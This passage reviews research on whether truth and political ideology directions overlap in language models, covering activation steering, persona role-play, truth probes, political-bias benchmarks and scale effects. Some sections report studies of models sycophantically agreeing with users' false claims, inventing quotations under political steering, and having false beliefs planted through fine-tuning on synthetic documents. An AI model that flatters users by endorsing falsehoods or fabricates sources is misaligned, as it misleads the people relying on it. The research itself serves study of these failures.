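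The argument has a moral part and a factual part. The moral part is that developers interpret harmlessness as avoiding hate speech, exclusion and unfair treatment, which are central concerns of progressive politics. Conservatives tend to give more weight to loyalty, authority and sanctity, which developers don't ask models to promote in their guidelines. The factual part is that an honest model follows the best evidence or expert consensus. Denial of climate change and of vaccines' effectiveness is more common on the far right, so an honest model will contradict that side more often. Hagendorff cites Fulay and colleagues as evidence that training models to favour truth makes them more left-leaning, and suggests that scientific consensus on climate and public health is the likely reason.

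The results by topic don't fit that explanation well. Fulay and colleagues removed explicitly political material, including questions about climate change, from the training data. The truth-trained models then showed an unremarkable lean on climate and were almost neutral on healthcare. They favoured left-leaning statements most strongly on labour unions, a topic with no comparable scientific consensus.

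Honesty also constrains factual claims far more than policy preferences. A model can be accurate about human-caused warming without favouring either a carbon tax or investment in nuclear power. Most political bias tests mix facts and policies, so a left-leaning score may reflect both accuracy and values.

The moral part of the argument depends on choices that developers could make differently. Hagendorff acknowledges that a different form of alignment might emphasise community and authority, and that current practice doesn't consider those values. The left lean is therefore predictable under present guidelines, but a harmless model need not have it. Someone who thinks that weakening families or communities is a serious harm could accept the goal of harmlessness and draw conservative conclusions from it.

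Hagendorff also attributes the lean to post-training, not pre-training data. But in OLMo 3, whose training data is public at every stage, Ceron and colleagues found that the base version already supported and opposed the same kinds of policy as the later versions. Post-training may still strengthen the lean, since left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by about six to one in the first post-training dataset and by less than two to one in the main pre-training data. In line with this, *Only a Little to the Left* (Faulborn, Sen and colleagues, 2025) found that instruction-tuned models generally leaned further left than base models. It also found that the measurements were often unstable and that the popular Political Compass test exaggerated the lean of some models.

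Developers can change a model's political output fairly easily. In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025), a model fine-tuned to be right-wing gave mostly right-leaning policy recommendations. Hagendorff could reply that such a model is no longer properly aligned. But according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, the political economist Andrew Hall and two coauthors found that a small change to the prompt led many models to give answers that users saw as more neutral and trusted more. Hagendorff's reply is harder to make about that result. If those answers are also as accurate as before, an honest model can avoid at least some of the lean. Testing that would require measuring factual accuracy and political slant in the same answers.

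## Does steering one concept change the other?

Researchers can test whether accuracy and political slant affect each other by steering a model on one and scoring its answers on the other. One study steered models on hallucination and scored their answers on politics. The main studies that steer models politically did not score factual accuracy, so there are only hints about how political steering affects it.

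### From hallucination to politics

In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) steered the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B to try to make them hallucinate less. They gave each steered model 750 pairs of statements from TwinViews-13k and counted how often it agreed with the left-leaning one. The largest shifts from the unsteered models were 28 percentage points to the left and 25 to the right. Gemma moved left and Llama moved right. Sampling error with 750 pairs is about 2 points, so chance can't explain shifts this large.

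Siu and colleagues call such side effects entanglement and summarise them in one number:

E = √[(1/n) Σ (s_d − u_d)²]

Here n is the number of datasets that test something other than the steered behaviour, u_d is the unsteered model's score on dataset d, and s_d is the steered model's score. With four datasets, E is 10 points if one score shifts by 20 points and the others don't change, or if all four shift by 10 points. Squaring removes the sign, so shifts to the left and to the right both raise E. Only the separate TwinViews scores show which way a model moved.

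To limit general damage, Siu and colleagues measured how much steering changed the models' next-token probabilities on ordinary instructions. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p log(p/q), where p and q are a token's probabilities in the two versions of the model, and discarded any setting with an average above 0.1. The divergence is 0 if nothing changes and about 0.1 if two equally likely tokens become 72% and 28% likely. Without this filter, entanglement from hallucination steering often more than doubled, and the political swings in Gemma and Llama were especially large.

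However, the filter affected only a few settings. Siu and colleagues took five steering methods and used validation questions to choose the best layer and strength for each. When they steered against hallucination about a supplied text, dropping the filter changed that choice for one method in Gemma and two in Llama, so any extra political movement must have come from those three. The Gemma method ablates the mean-difference direction, while the two Llama methods add a direction along which activations vary most. The models' opposite political shifts may therefore partly reflect different kinds of steering.

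For one of the methods that add a direction, the sign of the best strength also differed between models. The search allowed negative strengths, and the best setting subtracted the direction in Gemma and added it in Llama. The political shifts would therefore have had opposite signs even if the direction had the same relation to politics in both models.

The large political swings in this study came from steering against what Siu and colleagues call intrinsic hallucination, which means being unfaithful to a supplied text. Reducing this kind of hallucination is also not the same as making a model more truthful. In about a fifth of the training examples, the text contradicted what the model knew, and the answer in the text was counted as correct. For example, if a passage claimed that Toronto is in Japan, a faithful model would answer "Japan". In nearly half of the examples, the text didn't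 contain the answer and the model had to say so. The resulting direction may have more to do with following a prompt or declining to answer than with truth.

Siu and colleagues also steered models against unsupported factual claims, using questions based on Wikipedia. This target is closer to truth in the sense used here. The steering barely worked in Gemma and Qwen. In Llama, two methods raised accuracy by roughly half from a low starting point, but Siu and colleagues do not single out this steering as having large political effects.

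It is unclear whether the steering reliably reduced hallucination in Gemma. Siu and colleagues write that hallucination fell in both Gemma and Llama where the political swings occurred. But with the filter on, four of the five methods worsened Gemma's average across both kinds of hallucination. A political shift after steering that failed to reduce hallucination is weak evidence of how truth and politics are related.

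They repeated the experiments on Qwen models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters to check whether their findings held at other sizes. They report that the ranking of methods, by improvement per unit of entanglement, was stable, but the method that ranked first for hallucination in the two larger models ranked third in the smallest. This check compared the methods' overall trade-offs, so it doesn't establish whether a model's politics shift the same way at every size.

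### From politics to facts

Tam steered Llama 3.1 8B along the partisan direction fitted to tweets from members of Congress. The model completed 150 prompts on contested issues while Tam changed its activations at layer 18 by 15–30% of their length. Steering often reversed the stance of its completions. For example, the model wrote that Medicare for All would give every American comprehensive health insurance when Tam steered it left, and that the policy was "a nightmare for taxpayers" when he steered it right.

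On other prompts, steering changed only the tone or the authorities cited. Both outputs opposed repealing Obamacare, but the left-steered one quoted a Democratic senator and the right-steered one cited medical associations. Some outputs shifted in the opposite direction from the steering. On adding seats to the Supreme Court, steering left produced a warning against the idea, while steering right produced an argument that it would be constitutional. Tam reports no ratings of the 150 outputs and no comparison with random directions, so it is hard to tell how consistent the effect was.

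The steered model also invented quotations from real people. At the weakest strength, steering right produced a statement, attributed to the Republican representative Mo Brooks, that Medicare for All would raise taxes by 20–30%. Tam could find no source for it. The model attributed other invented quotations to senators, doctors and commentators, usually ones who fitted the side Tam was steering toward. Tam concludes that the partisan direction carries information about who tends to say what.

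These quotations are false, but they don't show that political steering makes a model worse at telling true from false. Tam did not score the steered model on a factual benchmark or report how often the unsteered model invents quotations. Ablating the partisan direction also produced a fabrication, an opinion column with a fake byline. An unfinished sentence about a political controversy resembles the opening of a news article, and news articles quote people. Steering may simply have made the model more likely to write in that style.

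Ablation also had uneven effects on slant. After ablation, the model responded to a prompt about Bernie Sanders with a plain biographical description, but it still gave a conservative framing of Medicare for All and a left-leaning one of repealing Obamacare. Tam suggests that the remaining slant may be spread through the model's weights, lie in other dimensions or reappear in later layers.

Some of Tam's prompts had no explicit political content. For a question about the American Dream, steering left produced a passage about the writer Ta-Nehisi Coates, and steering right produced one about a conservative radio show. When asked where to move, the model suggested cities such as Portland and Seattle when steered left, and Omaha and Tulsa when steered right. Tam judged that answers about which car to buy or how to power a home did not change along partisan lines. These results are some evidence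 that the weakest steering didn't just damage the model's output in general, but they come from a handful of prompts, none of which tested a fact with a clear answer.

Kim and colleagues measured the political effect of steering more systematically, by adding their ideology directions to the outputs of 16 to 96 attention heads in three 7-billion-parameter models and generating 1,134 short essays on nine issues. GPT-4o rated each essay from strongly conservative to strongly liberal. Its ratings on a sample had closely matched those of ten people from across the political spectrum. When at least 64 heads were steered, the correlation between steering strength and slant was 0.607 for Llama 2, 0.396 for Mistral and 0.381 for Vicuna. At strengths beyond 30 on their scale, the text became incoherent or incomplete.

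Kim and colleagues rated the essays only for slant, but someone could also use them to study truth by checking their factual claims, since two of the nine issues were climate change and trust in science. This would require counting errors per claim instead of per essay, because steering left tended to produce longer essays on some issues, including climate change.

Steering also worked on two events that happened after Llama 2's training data ended, a nuclear energy law and a car workers' strike. The model could not have been recalling facts about these events, so steering can change its slant without changing what it recalls. This fits the idea that ideology can vary separately from factual knowledge, but it doesn't show that steering leaves knowledge intact on topics the training data covered.

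Zhang used the same steering method to test whether the ideology direction affects tasks other than expressing an opinion. In one task, models judged whether 240 statements leaned liberal or conservative. GPT-4o-mini had written the statements in the voices of 40 members of Congress. Llama 2 labelled most of the statements conservative when steered strongly to the left, and liberal when steered strongly to the right. Political steering therefore changed its answers to a question about the content of a text. Answering such a question is closer to making a factual judgement than writing an essay is, although no one had checked which label was correct for each statement.

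The table shows correlations between steering strength and the average label. A negative number means steering left made the model label more statements as conservative, as it did in Llama 2.

| Model | 8 heads steered | 16 heads | 32 heads | 64 heads | 96 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | −0.98 | −0.99 | −0.97 | −0.72 | −0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 0.43 | −0.55 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.67 | 0.35 | −0.99 | −0.91 | −0.81 |

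Zhang emphasises that Llama 3.1 mostly behaved opposite to the other two models, and suggests that it treats being liberal and seeing liberal bias as the same thing. But the sign of the correlation also changes within Llama 3.1 and within Qwen, depending on how many heads Zhang steered. Each correlation is based on only seven averages, one for each steering strength, and a high correlation can come from a small change in the labels. A difference in sign between two models is therefore weak evidence that they represent ideology differently.

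Simulated votes were harder to steer. All three models chose Joe Biden over Donald Trump almost regardless of the steering when they were told to answer as a liberal. Llama 2 became more likely to choose Biden when it was told to answer as a conservative and Zhang steered it to the right. Zhang adds in the later thesis that these instructions may fix a model's political position too firmly for steering to change it. If so, a factual test that used such instructions could also miss an effect of steering.

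Zhang also asked Llama 2 to rewrite the statements neutrally. Steering the model left added phrases such as "systemic oppression", while steering it strongly right often made the text less coherent. Steering by the same amount in opposite directions can thus reduce coherence by different amounts. If a right-steered model did worse on a factual test, the cause could be incoherence rather than conservative views.

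Wang and colleagues steered truthfulness in six models and also steered political polarity in one of them, Llama 3 8B. Their set-up for that model is the most convenient one for a direct test. Scoring the truth directions on TwinViews-13k and the political ones on TruthfulQA, instead of the other way round, would measure how steering each concept affects the other.

In their results, steering Llama 2 7B with a single truth direction raised the proportion of true answers from 94% to 96% but lowered the proportion of informative ones from 63% to 55%. The scoring model counts "I have no comment" as true, so a model can score higher by avoiding questions. Political steering that made a model more evasive could therefore appear to make it more truthful.

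### What can a side effect prove?

If every model had the same axis for truth and politics, making models more truthful would move their politics in the same direction. Gemma and Llama shifted in opposite political directions, but this is only weak evidence against a universal axis, because the steering differed between the two models and wasn't aimed purely at truth. Truth and politics could still overlap within each model, with truth lying partly along the left-wing direction in one model and partly along the right-wing direction in another.

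Steering can also cause an apparent political shift by damaging the model. A model that can no longer process the statements and picks at random will choose the left-leaning one half the time. If it chose the left-leaning statement 75% of the time before steering, the damage would look like a 25-point shift to the right. Random answers are a less likely explanation for the 28-point shift to the left, because the model would have had to choose the left-leaning statement only 22% of the time before steering.

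The answer format may also have affected the results. Siu and colleagues asked the models to reply with a letter, but across all their steering experiments with the filter on, 67% of Llama's answers to TwinViews and 35% of Gemma's were invalid. They therefore scored the models by comparing the probabilities of the two letters, even when the model would have written something else. Steering that makes one letter more likely regardless of the question can change this score without changing any political preference. Siu and colleagues describe large political swings in Llama and Gemma but not in Qwen, whose answers were almost all valid, though with only three models this could be a coincidence.

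Siu and colleagues suggest a different explanation, superposition, which would make the direction for one behaviour overlap slightly with directions for unrelated ones. Steering strongly along that direction could then shift political answers even if the model doesn't meaningfully connect the two concepts. They present this as a hypothesis and did not test it.

The most important control is a set of random directions that disrupt the model as much as the truth direction does. Researchers could compute these from shuffled truth labels and scale each one until it causes the same KL divergence on ordinary text as the truth direction. If the truth direction then shifts political answers further than 99% of the random directions do, general damage to the model and accidental overlap are unlikely to explain the shift. Researchers should also ask each political question twice, with the options in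 opposite orders, so that a preference for one answer letter cancels out.

Steering both toward and away from truth would help too. Suppose a model chooses left-leaning statements 75% of the time without steering, 60% after steering toward truth and 70% after steering away from it. Both changes are to the right, by 15 and 5 points. Their average, 10 points, doesn't depend on which way the model is steered and is probably damage. The remaining 5 points change sign when the steering is reversed. Damage can differ between steering toward truth and away from it, as in Zhang's rewriting task, so the same calculation is needed for the random directions.

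If a specific effect remains, researchers can test whether it comes from overlap between the two directions. They can steer along v − (v·u)u, where v is the truth direction and u is the ideology direction scaled to length one. The subtraction removes the part of v that lies along u. If the political shift disappears, the overlap was probably responsible. If it persists, it must have another source, such as a different ideology direction or an interaction in later layers.

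Testing on the balanced claims described earlier, half of them true and half welcome to each side, would distinguish whether political steering damages a model's factual judgement in general or makes it partisan. General damage should reduce accuracy on claims welcome to either side. If steering right instead makes the model accept more claims that the right welcomes and reject more that the left welcomes, it will do better on true claims the right welcomes and false claims the left welcomes, and worse on the other two kinds. These changes could cancel out, leaving overall accuracy unchanged even though the model's factual judgements had become partisan.

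## Does a political context change what a model represents as true?

Developers who want a model to sound partisan usually write a prompt, because that is easier than steering the model's activations. Suppose a prompt tells a model to speak as a Republican who opposed the Affordable Care Act, and the model then falsely claims that the share of Americans without health insurance rose between 2010 and 2016. The model may still represent the claim as false and assert it only to stay in character, in which case a truth probe could detect the falsehood. But the prompt may also have changed the model's internal truth signal, so that the probe would score the claim as true.

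### Playing a historical figure

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* studied this with historical figures rather than political parties. The researchers had the instruction-tuned Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 8B play 15 personas, ten of them real people, such as Charles Darwin and Richard Nixon, and five of them general types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each persona, they generated 120 false statements that the person would have believed and 120 false statements on similar topics that the person would have rejected. Darwin, for example, would have believed that a "luminiferous aether" carries light waves. Because all the statements are false by today's knowledge, truth can't explain why a persona would change the two sets' scores differently.

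The researchers fitted a truth probe to plain facts and measured

gap = (change in score of believed falsehoods) − (change in score of rejected falsehoods)

Role-play tended to lower the scores of all kinds of statement, but the scores of believed falsehoods fell least. In Llama, the gap was 0.86 when a system prompt described the persona and 0.93 after fine-tuning on 300 answers written in character. The gap was positive for all 15 personas with both methods.

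These gaps are in the probe's raw units. On a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1, fine-tuning raised the scores of believed falsehoods by only 0.05. The persona changed how the falsehoods ranked against one another but didn't make the probe score them as true.

Stronger training moved the signal further. In character training, the model learns to prefer answers that fit a written description of the person's worldview, then trains on self-descriptions written in character. For comparison, the researchers also tested a Llama model fine-tuned on bad medical advice, which is known to make models harmful in unrelated ways. They then put a false claim in the model's side of a conversation and challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree."

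| Training (Llama 3.3 70B) | Shift toward true | Defends the claim | Reasons from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-character answers | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | 0.12–0.20, depending on layer | 62% | 70% |
| Bad medical advice | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The rows are only roughly comparable. The character-training shift is measured relative to rejected falsehoods, and the 0.28 is for denials of historical atrocities and praise for the people responsible. Still, the last row shows that training on data that contains no history can move the truth signal on politically charged history.

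The results also depend on whether a probe fitted to plain text works on text in chat format. In Llama, the probe's AUROC on chat text was 0.92 at layer 56 but no better than chance at layers 24 to 30. Some of the supporting results, including a control that used facts about the wrong persona, come from layer 30, so they are weak evidence.

The researchers' probe for what an era believed was 95.2% accurate, and its cosine with the truth probe was −0.003. A plain cosine near zero is weak evidence that the two are separate. The truth probe's scores are better evidence, averaging −1.10 for falsehoods the era believed, −0.97 for falsehoods it rejected and 0.41 for truths it accepted. The truth probe therefore barely responds to whether a historical figure would have agreed with a statement. The belief probe's accuracy may be partly due to wording, since a language model wrote the two sets of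 statements from different instructions.

A partisan persona could move the truth signal more than the Darwin persona did, because many current texts assert the false claims popular in one party, while modern texts that mention the aether mostly treat it as a discarded theory. The Nixon persona tested what someone of his time would have believed rather than what Republicans believe. The same design would apply directly to parties, using one false claim that the partisan would accept and another that the partisan would reject.

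### When a conversation moves the signal

Long conversations can have a much larger effect. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) paired yes-or-no questions with both answers, gave them to Gemma 3 27B, and fitted a probe to the activations at the word "Yes" or "No". The first probe's classifications reversed when a prompt declared an "opposite day" and asked for wrong answers. The probe had apparently learned which answer the model was supposed to give, so they added opposite-day examples to the training data to find a direction that tracked the facts with or without that prompt.

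They then replayed two conversations that other models had produced. In one, the model discusses whether it is conscious. In the other, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The probe still gave correct answers higher scores than false ones on general science questions, but it gave false answers higher scores on questions about the conversation's topic. The model's answers changed in the same way. Its accuracy on general facts fell only from 99% to 95% in both conversations, while its accuracy on chakras fell from 78% to 0% and on consciousness from 86% to 36%.

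During a political conversation, a truth probe could classify every statement about cities correctly and still give reversed scores on the topic under discussion. Checking the probe on neutral facts would not reveal this error.

The most relevant case for politics is a scripted argument in which two copies of a model take opposite sides on whether they are conscious. The truth signal switched back and forth with the side the model was playing. Science fiction stories on similar themes had much less effect, so mentioning a claim isn't enough to cause the switching. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the signal depends on the model's role.

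They tested only a few conversations, and they assumed in their answer key that the model has no conscious experience, which some philosophers would dispute. The chakra questions avoid that problem. Their improved probe may also still partly track the expected answer, because opposite day is only one of many ways a context can change what the model is expected to say.

### Planting a false claim

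A conversation about chakras reversed the signal, but asking a model to play Darwin hardly changed it. The experiments used different models and probes, but the difference in text may also explain the results. The Darwin prompt described a person, while the conversation repeatedly asserted the claims that Lampinen and colleagues then tested.

An experiment on the same model, Llama 3.3 70B, supports this explanation. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to make the model accept 24 false claims, ranging from plausible recent events to an inverse cube law of gravity. One method used a system prompt that argued for the claim, chosen as the most convincing of 20. Another fine-tuned the model on 40,000 synthetic documents consistent with the claim, mixed with ordinary web text. After either method, a probe fitted to general knowledge usually scored the false claim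 as true and the fact it replaced as false. The main exceptions were the most absurd claims.

Two models can give the same probe result but differ in how firmly they hold to a claim. When Slocum and colleagues told the models to answer from common sense and first principles, the prompted model often returned to the true answer, while the document-trained model mostly kept to the false claim.

They also looked for any direction that could identify the planted falsehoods. They trained the smaller Llama 3.1 8B on 20 false and 20 true facts, and added 20 facts on which they had done no extra training. They fitted a probe to 59 of these 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one. The probe identified most of the falsehoods. Among the most plausible ones planted with documents, however, it missed all of those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about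 earlier events.

Partisan falsehoods are usually plausible and appear in many documents, so a model could learn to represent some of them the same way it represents facts. The experiment by Slocum and colleagues is an imperfect analogy, because they planted isolated facts, not a whole political outlook, and ordinary training data also contains rebuttals.

*Social Priors* extends the result to claims about groups of people. The researchers fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-32B on four sets of about 12,000 documents, each set giving a different account of why people use AI. In one account, most users want to help others, and in another, most want to exploit them. A truth direction fitted to the original model on statements about cities and translations scored the account each copy was trained on as more true than the alternatives. This also held when the researchers negated the claims. A claim about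 what most AI users want is more like partisan claims about welfare recipients or immigrants than like a fact about gravity, although the documents were not about parties.

### Agreeing with a user's false claim

A political falsehood can also come from the user, and a model may agree with it. Ying and colleagues found that truth probes do poorly on this kind of sycophantic lying. Pandey (2026) studied 12 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and argues in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* that the models still register the error.

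Pandey ranked each model's attention heads by how much their output changed when a user suggested a wrong answer to a trivia question instead of the right one. A second ranking used statements the model had to judge true or false. In Gemma 2 2B, which has 208 heads, the two rankings shared 13 of their top 15 heads, compared with about one expected by chance. The median overlap across the models was 67%. In the eight models tested this way, shuffling the heads within each layer almost never produced as much overlap. Even unrelated tasks overlap somewhat, with comparisons with sentiment and topic giving 4 to 7 times the chance level, but tasks involving correctness gave 12 to 25 times.

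Switching off the 13 shared heads in Gemma raised its rate of sycophantic agreement from 28% to 81%, while its factual accuracy barely changed, from 69% to 70%. Switching off random heads with outputs of similar size had about a sixth of the effect on the model's preference between agreeing and disagreeing. In Qwen3 8B, switching off the shared heads had the opposite effect, reducing agreement by 61 percentage points.

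The two tasks may share heads because both present an answer and ask the model whether that answer is correct, and the model checks it the same way in each. This would mean that a user's stated belief doesn't prevent the check, but it wouldn't answer the question Ying and colleagues tested, which is whether the model's own sycophantic answer carries a clear signal of falsehood.

Pandey also examined agreement with opinions that have no correct answer. The same heads were often involved, but the opinion direction was nearly perpendicular to the one for factual correctness, with a cosine below 0.14 in absolute value. The published example is the opinion that pineapple belongs on pizza, so the result is weak evidence about political opinions.

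### Do factual errors lean one way?

If a model's truth signal favours one side even without a political prompt, its errors on checkable political questions should tend to favour that side too. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, tested 20 models on published findings about economic cause and effect. Each question described a setting and asked whether one thing raised another, lowered it, had no significant effect or had mixed effects. The answers people expect can differ with their politics. For example, people who favour markets tend to expect a higher minimum wage to reduce employment, while those who favour government intervention tend not to.

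Four language models classified what the intervention side and the market side would each expect on 10,490 questions, without access to the published results. They classified the two sides as disagreeing on 1,056 of the questions. Two economists reviewed a sample of 126 classifications; one accepted 94% and the other 98%. The published result matched the intervention side's expectation on 507 of the contested questions and the market side's on 371.

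The 13 closed models were right on 72.5% of the questions where the evidence favoured intervention and on 64.1% of those where it favoured markets. For the seven open models, the figures were 66.1% and 51.9%. Seventeen of the 20 models did better when the evidence favoured intervention. The other three, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, did slightly better when it favoured markets.

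When Lee and colleagues matched the two groups of questions by topic and by a model's difficulty ratings, the average gap shrank only from 10.5 to 9.5 points, so greater difficulty on the market side seems to explain little of it. Errors also leaned toward intervention in 15 of the 20 models, even though a wrong answer can favour intervention only where the market side is right, and the full set had fewer of those questions. Once the groups were equal in size, errors leaned that way in 18 models.

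A model could show this pattern without any ideological preference if its guesses matched the balance of published results, which favoured intervention on 58% of these questions. Suppose a model can reliably answer half of the questions and, on the rest, picks the intervention side at random 58% of the time. It will be right on 79% of the questions where that side is right and on 71% of the others. Matching by difficulty wouldn't remove this 8-point gap. The models' answers did favour intervention at about this rate, 59.5% of the time. Two Qwen base models already had gaps of 10 and 11.5 points, and their instruction-tuned versions had gaps of 20 and 16, so fine-tuning may have added to a tendency from pre-training.

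Wang, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Hallucinations*, looked for a similar lean in what models add to the news. They asked four models, GPT-4o mini and three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, one question about each of 21,727 US political articles. The models had to answer from the article alone. An automatic checker found that 8% to 21% of the sentences in their answers were unsupported or contradicted by the article. A separate classifier labelled 67.5% of these sentences left-leaning. The proportion was still 63.2% for articles from right-leaning sources.

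Unlike the quotations that Tam's model invented under steering, these additions appeared without any political push, but it isn't clear that they lean left. Wang and colleagues compared the proportion labeled left-leaning with 50%, which is the right baseline only if the classifier doesn't tend to label ordinary sentences as left-leaning. They trained it on whole articles, where its F1 score, a measure of accuracy, was only 0.74, and then applied it to single sentences. They argue that random errors would hide a lean instead of creating one. That is true if the errors are equally common in both directions, but they didn't test this. Running the classifier on the supported sentences in the same answers would provide a better baseline. Unsupported sentences can also be true, so the additions aren't necessarily errors.

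### What a probe trained on neutral facts can tell us

When a model asserts a claim in a partisan voice, a low truth score suggests that it is role-playing, as the Llama model mostly did with historical figures. A high score is harder to interpret because it could come from good evidence, training text that repeats the claim, or the conversation itself.

Researchers can isolate the effect of the partisan prompt by scoring the same claims with and without it. For the opponent of the Affordable Care Act, they could compare the false claim about health insurance with a false claim that the left would welcome, such as that more US murders involve rifles than handguns. If the prompt raises the first score by 0.3 and the second by 0.1, the difference of 0.2 is specific to the claim that suits the persona. Repeating this with many such pairs, and with personas from both parties, would be the political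 version of the role-play experiment.

The probe also has to work in the conversation where it is used. Tests on city locations can't establish that, as the chakra case shows. A better test would use uncontroversial facts about the same subject, such as the year the Affordable Care Act became law. Even if the probe passes, comparing its scores with and without the political prompt shows only how the prompt changes them. If the model already favoured one side's claims before the prompt, researchers would need claims from both sides, balanced for truth, to detect it.

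## How do scale and post-training change the geometry?

A truth probe or partisan direction found in one model may not apply to a larger model, or to the same model before fine-tuning. Most published comparisons measure how well a probe detects a concept or how far a model's answers lean politically, and neither measurement gives the angle between the truth and ideology directions.

Suppose left-leaning and right-leaning statements differ by 1 unit along a small model's ideology direction, with normally distributed noise that has a standard deviation of 1. A probe along that direction has an AUROC of 0.76. If the difference is 3 units in a larger model with the same noise, the AUROC rises to 0.98, but the ideology direction's cosine with the truth direction can stay the same. The model's own lean can also stay the same, because a model can distinguish the two sides without favouring either.

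### Truth directions in larger models

Marks and Tegmark compared the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 (2023). They plotted activations for statements such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" and their "smaller than" counterparts. In the 7-billion model, the statements clustered by surface details, such as whether they contained the word "eighty". In the 13-billion model, true and false statements separated within each set, but the direction from false to true for "larger than" was opposite to the one for "smaller than". In the 70-billion model, both sets separated along the same direction.

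We would expect the reversal in the middle model if its most prominent feature were whether the first number is bigger, because a bigger first number makes a "larger than" statement true and a "smaller than" statement false. Marks and Tegmark suggest that models represent more general abstractions as they grow. On this account, small models mostly represent surface details, medium-sized models represent features that match truth for only some kinds of statement, and large models may represent something closer to truth itself.

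A similar progression appeared across the layers of the 13-billion-parameter model. The directions for plain and negated city statements were opposite in early layers, then perpendicular, and finally aligned. If we compare two models at the same layer, we could therefore mistake a difference in how far each has progressed through its computation for an effect of size. A "truth" direction fitted only to "larger than" statements might also represent the order of the numbers in one model and truth in the other, so its cosine with ideology could change even if the relation between truth and ideology did not.

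Larger size also strengthened some directions' effects on behaviour. On a scale where 1 means the model treats false Spanish translations as true, the mean-difference direction from both sets of number statements had an effect of 0.26 in the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.66 in the 70-billion-parameter one. But the direction from plain city statements had a smaller effect in the larger model.

Bao and colleagues found that probes trained on affirmative statements worked on negated statements about more topics in more capable models. Parameter count can't be the whole explanation, because the probes worked on four of the six topics in both Llama 2 13B and the newer but smaller Llama 3.1 8B. They worked on five in the base version of Llama 3.1 70B. These counts are crude, because Bao and colleagues treated any AUROC above 0.5 as a success.

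### Do larger models lean further left?

Exler and colleagues tested seven open models and found that the larger ones leaned further left on average. They asked each model to answer "yes", "neutral" or "no" to 38 statements from the Wahl-O-Mat, a German voting-advice tool, in German and in English, and calculated how closely it agreed with each party. They then gave the five main parties imaginary parliamentary seats in proportion to this agreement and averaged the parties' positions across those seats, from −1 for Die Linke on the left to 1 for the AfD on the right. The average lean to the left was 9% for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, 14% for those with 32 billion and 22% for those with 70 billion.

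The table gives the lean of each model, recalculated from the published agreement scores.

| Model | German | English | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 5% | 2% | 4% |
| Llama 2 7B | 8% | 14% | 11% |
| Llama 3 8B | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| DeepSeek R1 32B | 15% | 11% | 13% |
| Simplescaling S1 32B | 13% | 17% | 15% |
| Llama 2 70B | 17% | 22% | 19% |
| Llama 3 70B | 23% | 25% | 24% |

Model family accounts for part of the trend. Mistral answered "neutral" to all but three of the English statements, which places it near the centre regardless of any political lean it may have. Without Mistral, the smallest models' average lean is 12% instead of 9%. But the lean also grows with size within families, from 11% to 19% in Llama 2 and from 13% to 24% in Llama 3, so differences between families can't explain the whole trend.

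A larger model could also score further left just by answering more consistently. A model that gave Llama 3 70B's English answers to a random half of the statements and guessed "yes" or "no" on the rest would have a lean of about 13%, the same as Llama 3 8B. This is because random guesses agree with every party 50% of the time on average. Agreeing with the Greens also makes a model look centrist, because Exler and colleagues ordered the parties by where they sit in parliament, which puts the Greens at exactly zero on the scale.

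Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, similarly caution that when the smallest models they tested score near the centre of the Political Compass test, this may reflect a weak signal instead of centrist views. They tested eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models with 300 combinations of wording, language, answer format and other settings. They also varied the order and labels of the answers, so a model that guesses or always picks the first option ends up at the centre on average.

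Larger models may also be better at taking different political positions when asked. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) had models take the same test while playing 200,000 personas. Llama 3.1 70B's answers covered about 49% of the political compass, compared with 35% for the 8B version. This wider range doesn't mean that the larger model has a stronger political lean.

Studies disagree on how model size affects political lean. Faulborn and colleagues found that Llama and Falcon models with 13 or 40 billion parameters had political positions close to those of the 7-billion-parameter versions. But *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (2025) found that Qwen 72B and Llama 3 70B rated text about right-wing politicians more negatively, and text about left-wing politicians more positively, than their smaller versions did.

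*When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) tested news summaries instead of opinions. Each model received equal numbers of left, centre and right articles, and the researchers classified the slant of its summaries. The smallest Gemma 3 model's summaries were fairly balanced, but 63% of those from the 4-billion-parameter model and 66% from the 27-billion-parameter model leaned right. In Llama 3, the right-leaning share stayed between 50% and 56% at every size. The effect of size on political lean thus seems to depend on both the model family and the task.

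There is less evidence on how a model's size affects how well ideology can be read from its activations. In tests by Hu and colleagues, linear probes were only slightly less accurate in the smallest Llama model than in the 8-billion-parameter one, although the mean-difference method was much less accurate. A small model can therefore contain nearly as much readable political information as a larger one, even if its answers show less political lean.

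### Which directions survive post-training?

The truth direction for simple facts seems to change little when developers turn a base model into an assistant. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with a version fine-tuned on example answers and with the final instruction-tuned version. The three versions' mean-difference truth directions had high cosine similarity. A probe fitted to the base model classified statements about cities in the instruction-tuned model with 95.9% accuracy, compared with 94.7% for that model's own probe. On each of six kinds of fact, the two probes' accuracies differed by no more than 4 percentage points. The base model's direction also steered the instruction-tuned model about as well as that model's own direction did.

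These directions may partly represent the answer the model is about to give. Du and colleagues put four solved examples before each statement and used the activation at the end of the prompt, where the model was about to write "TRUE" or "FALSE".

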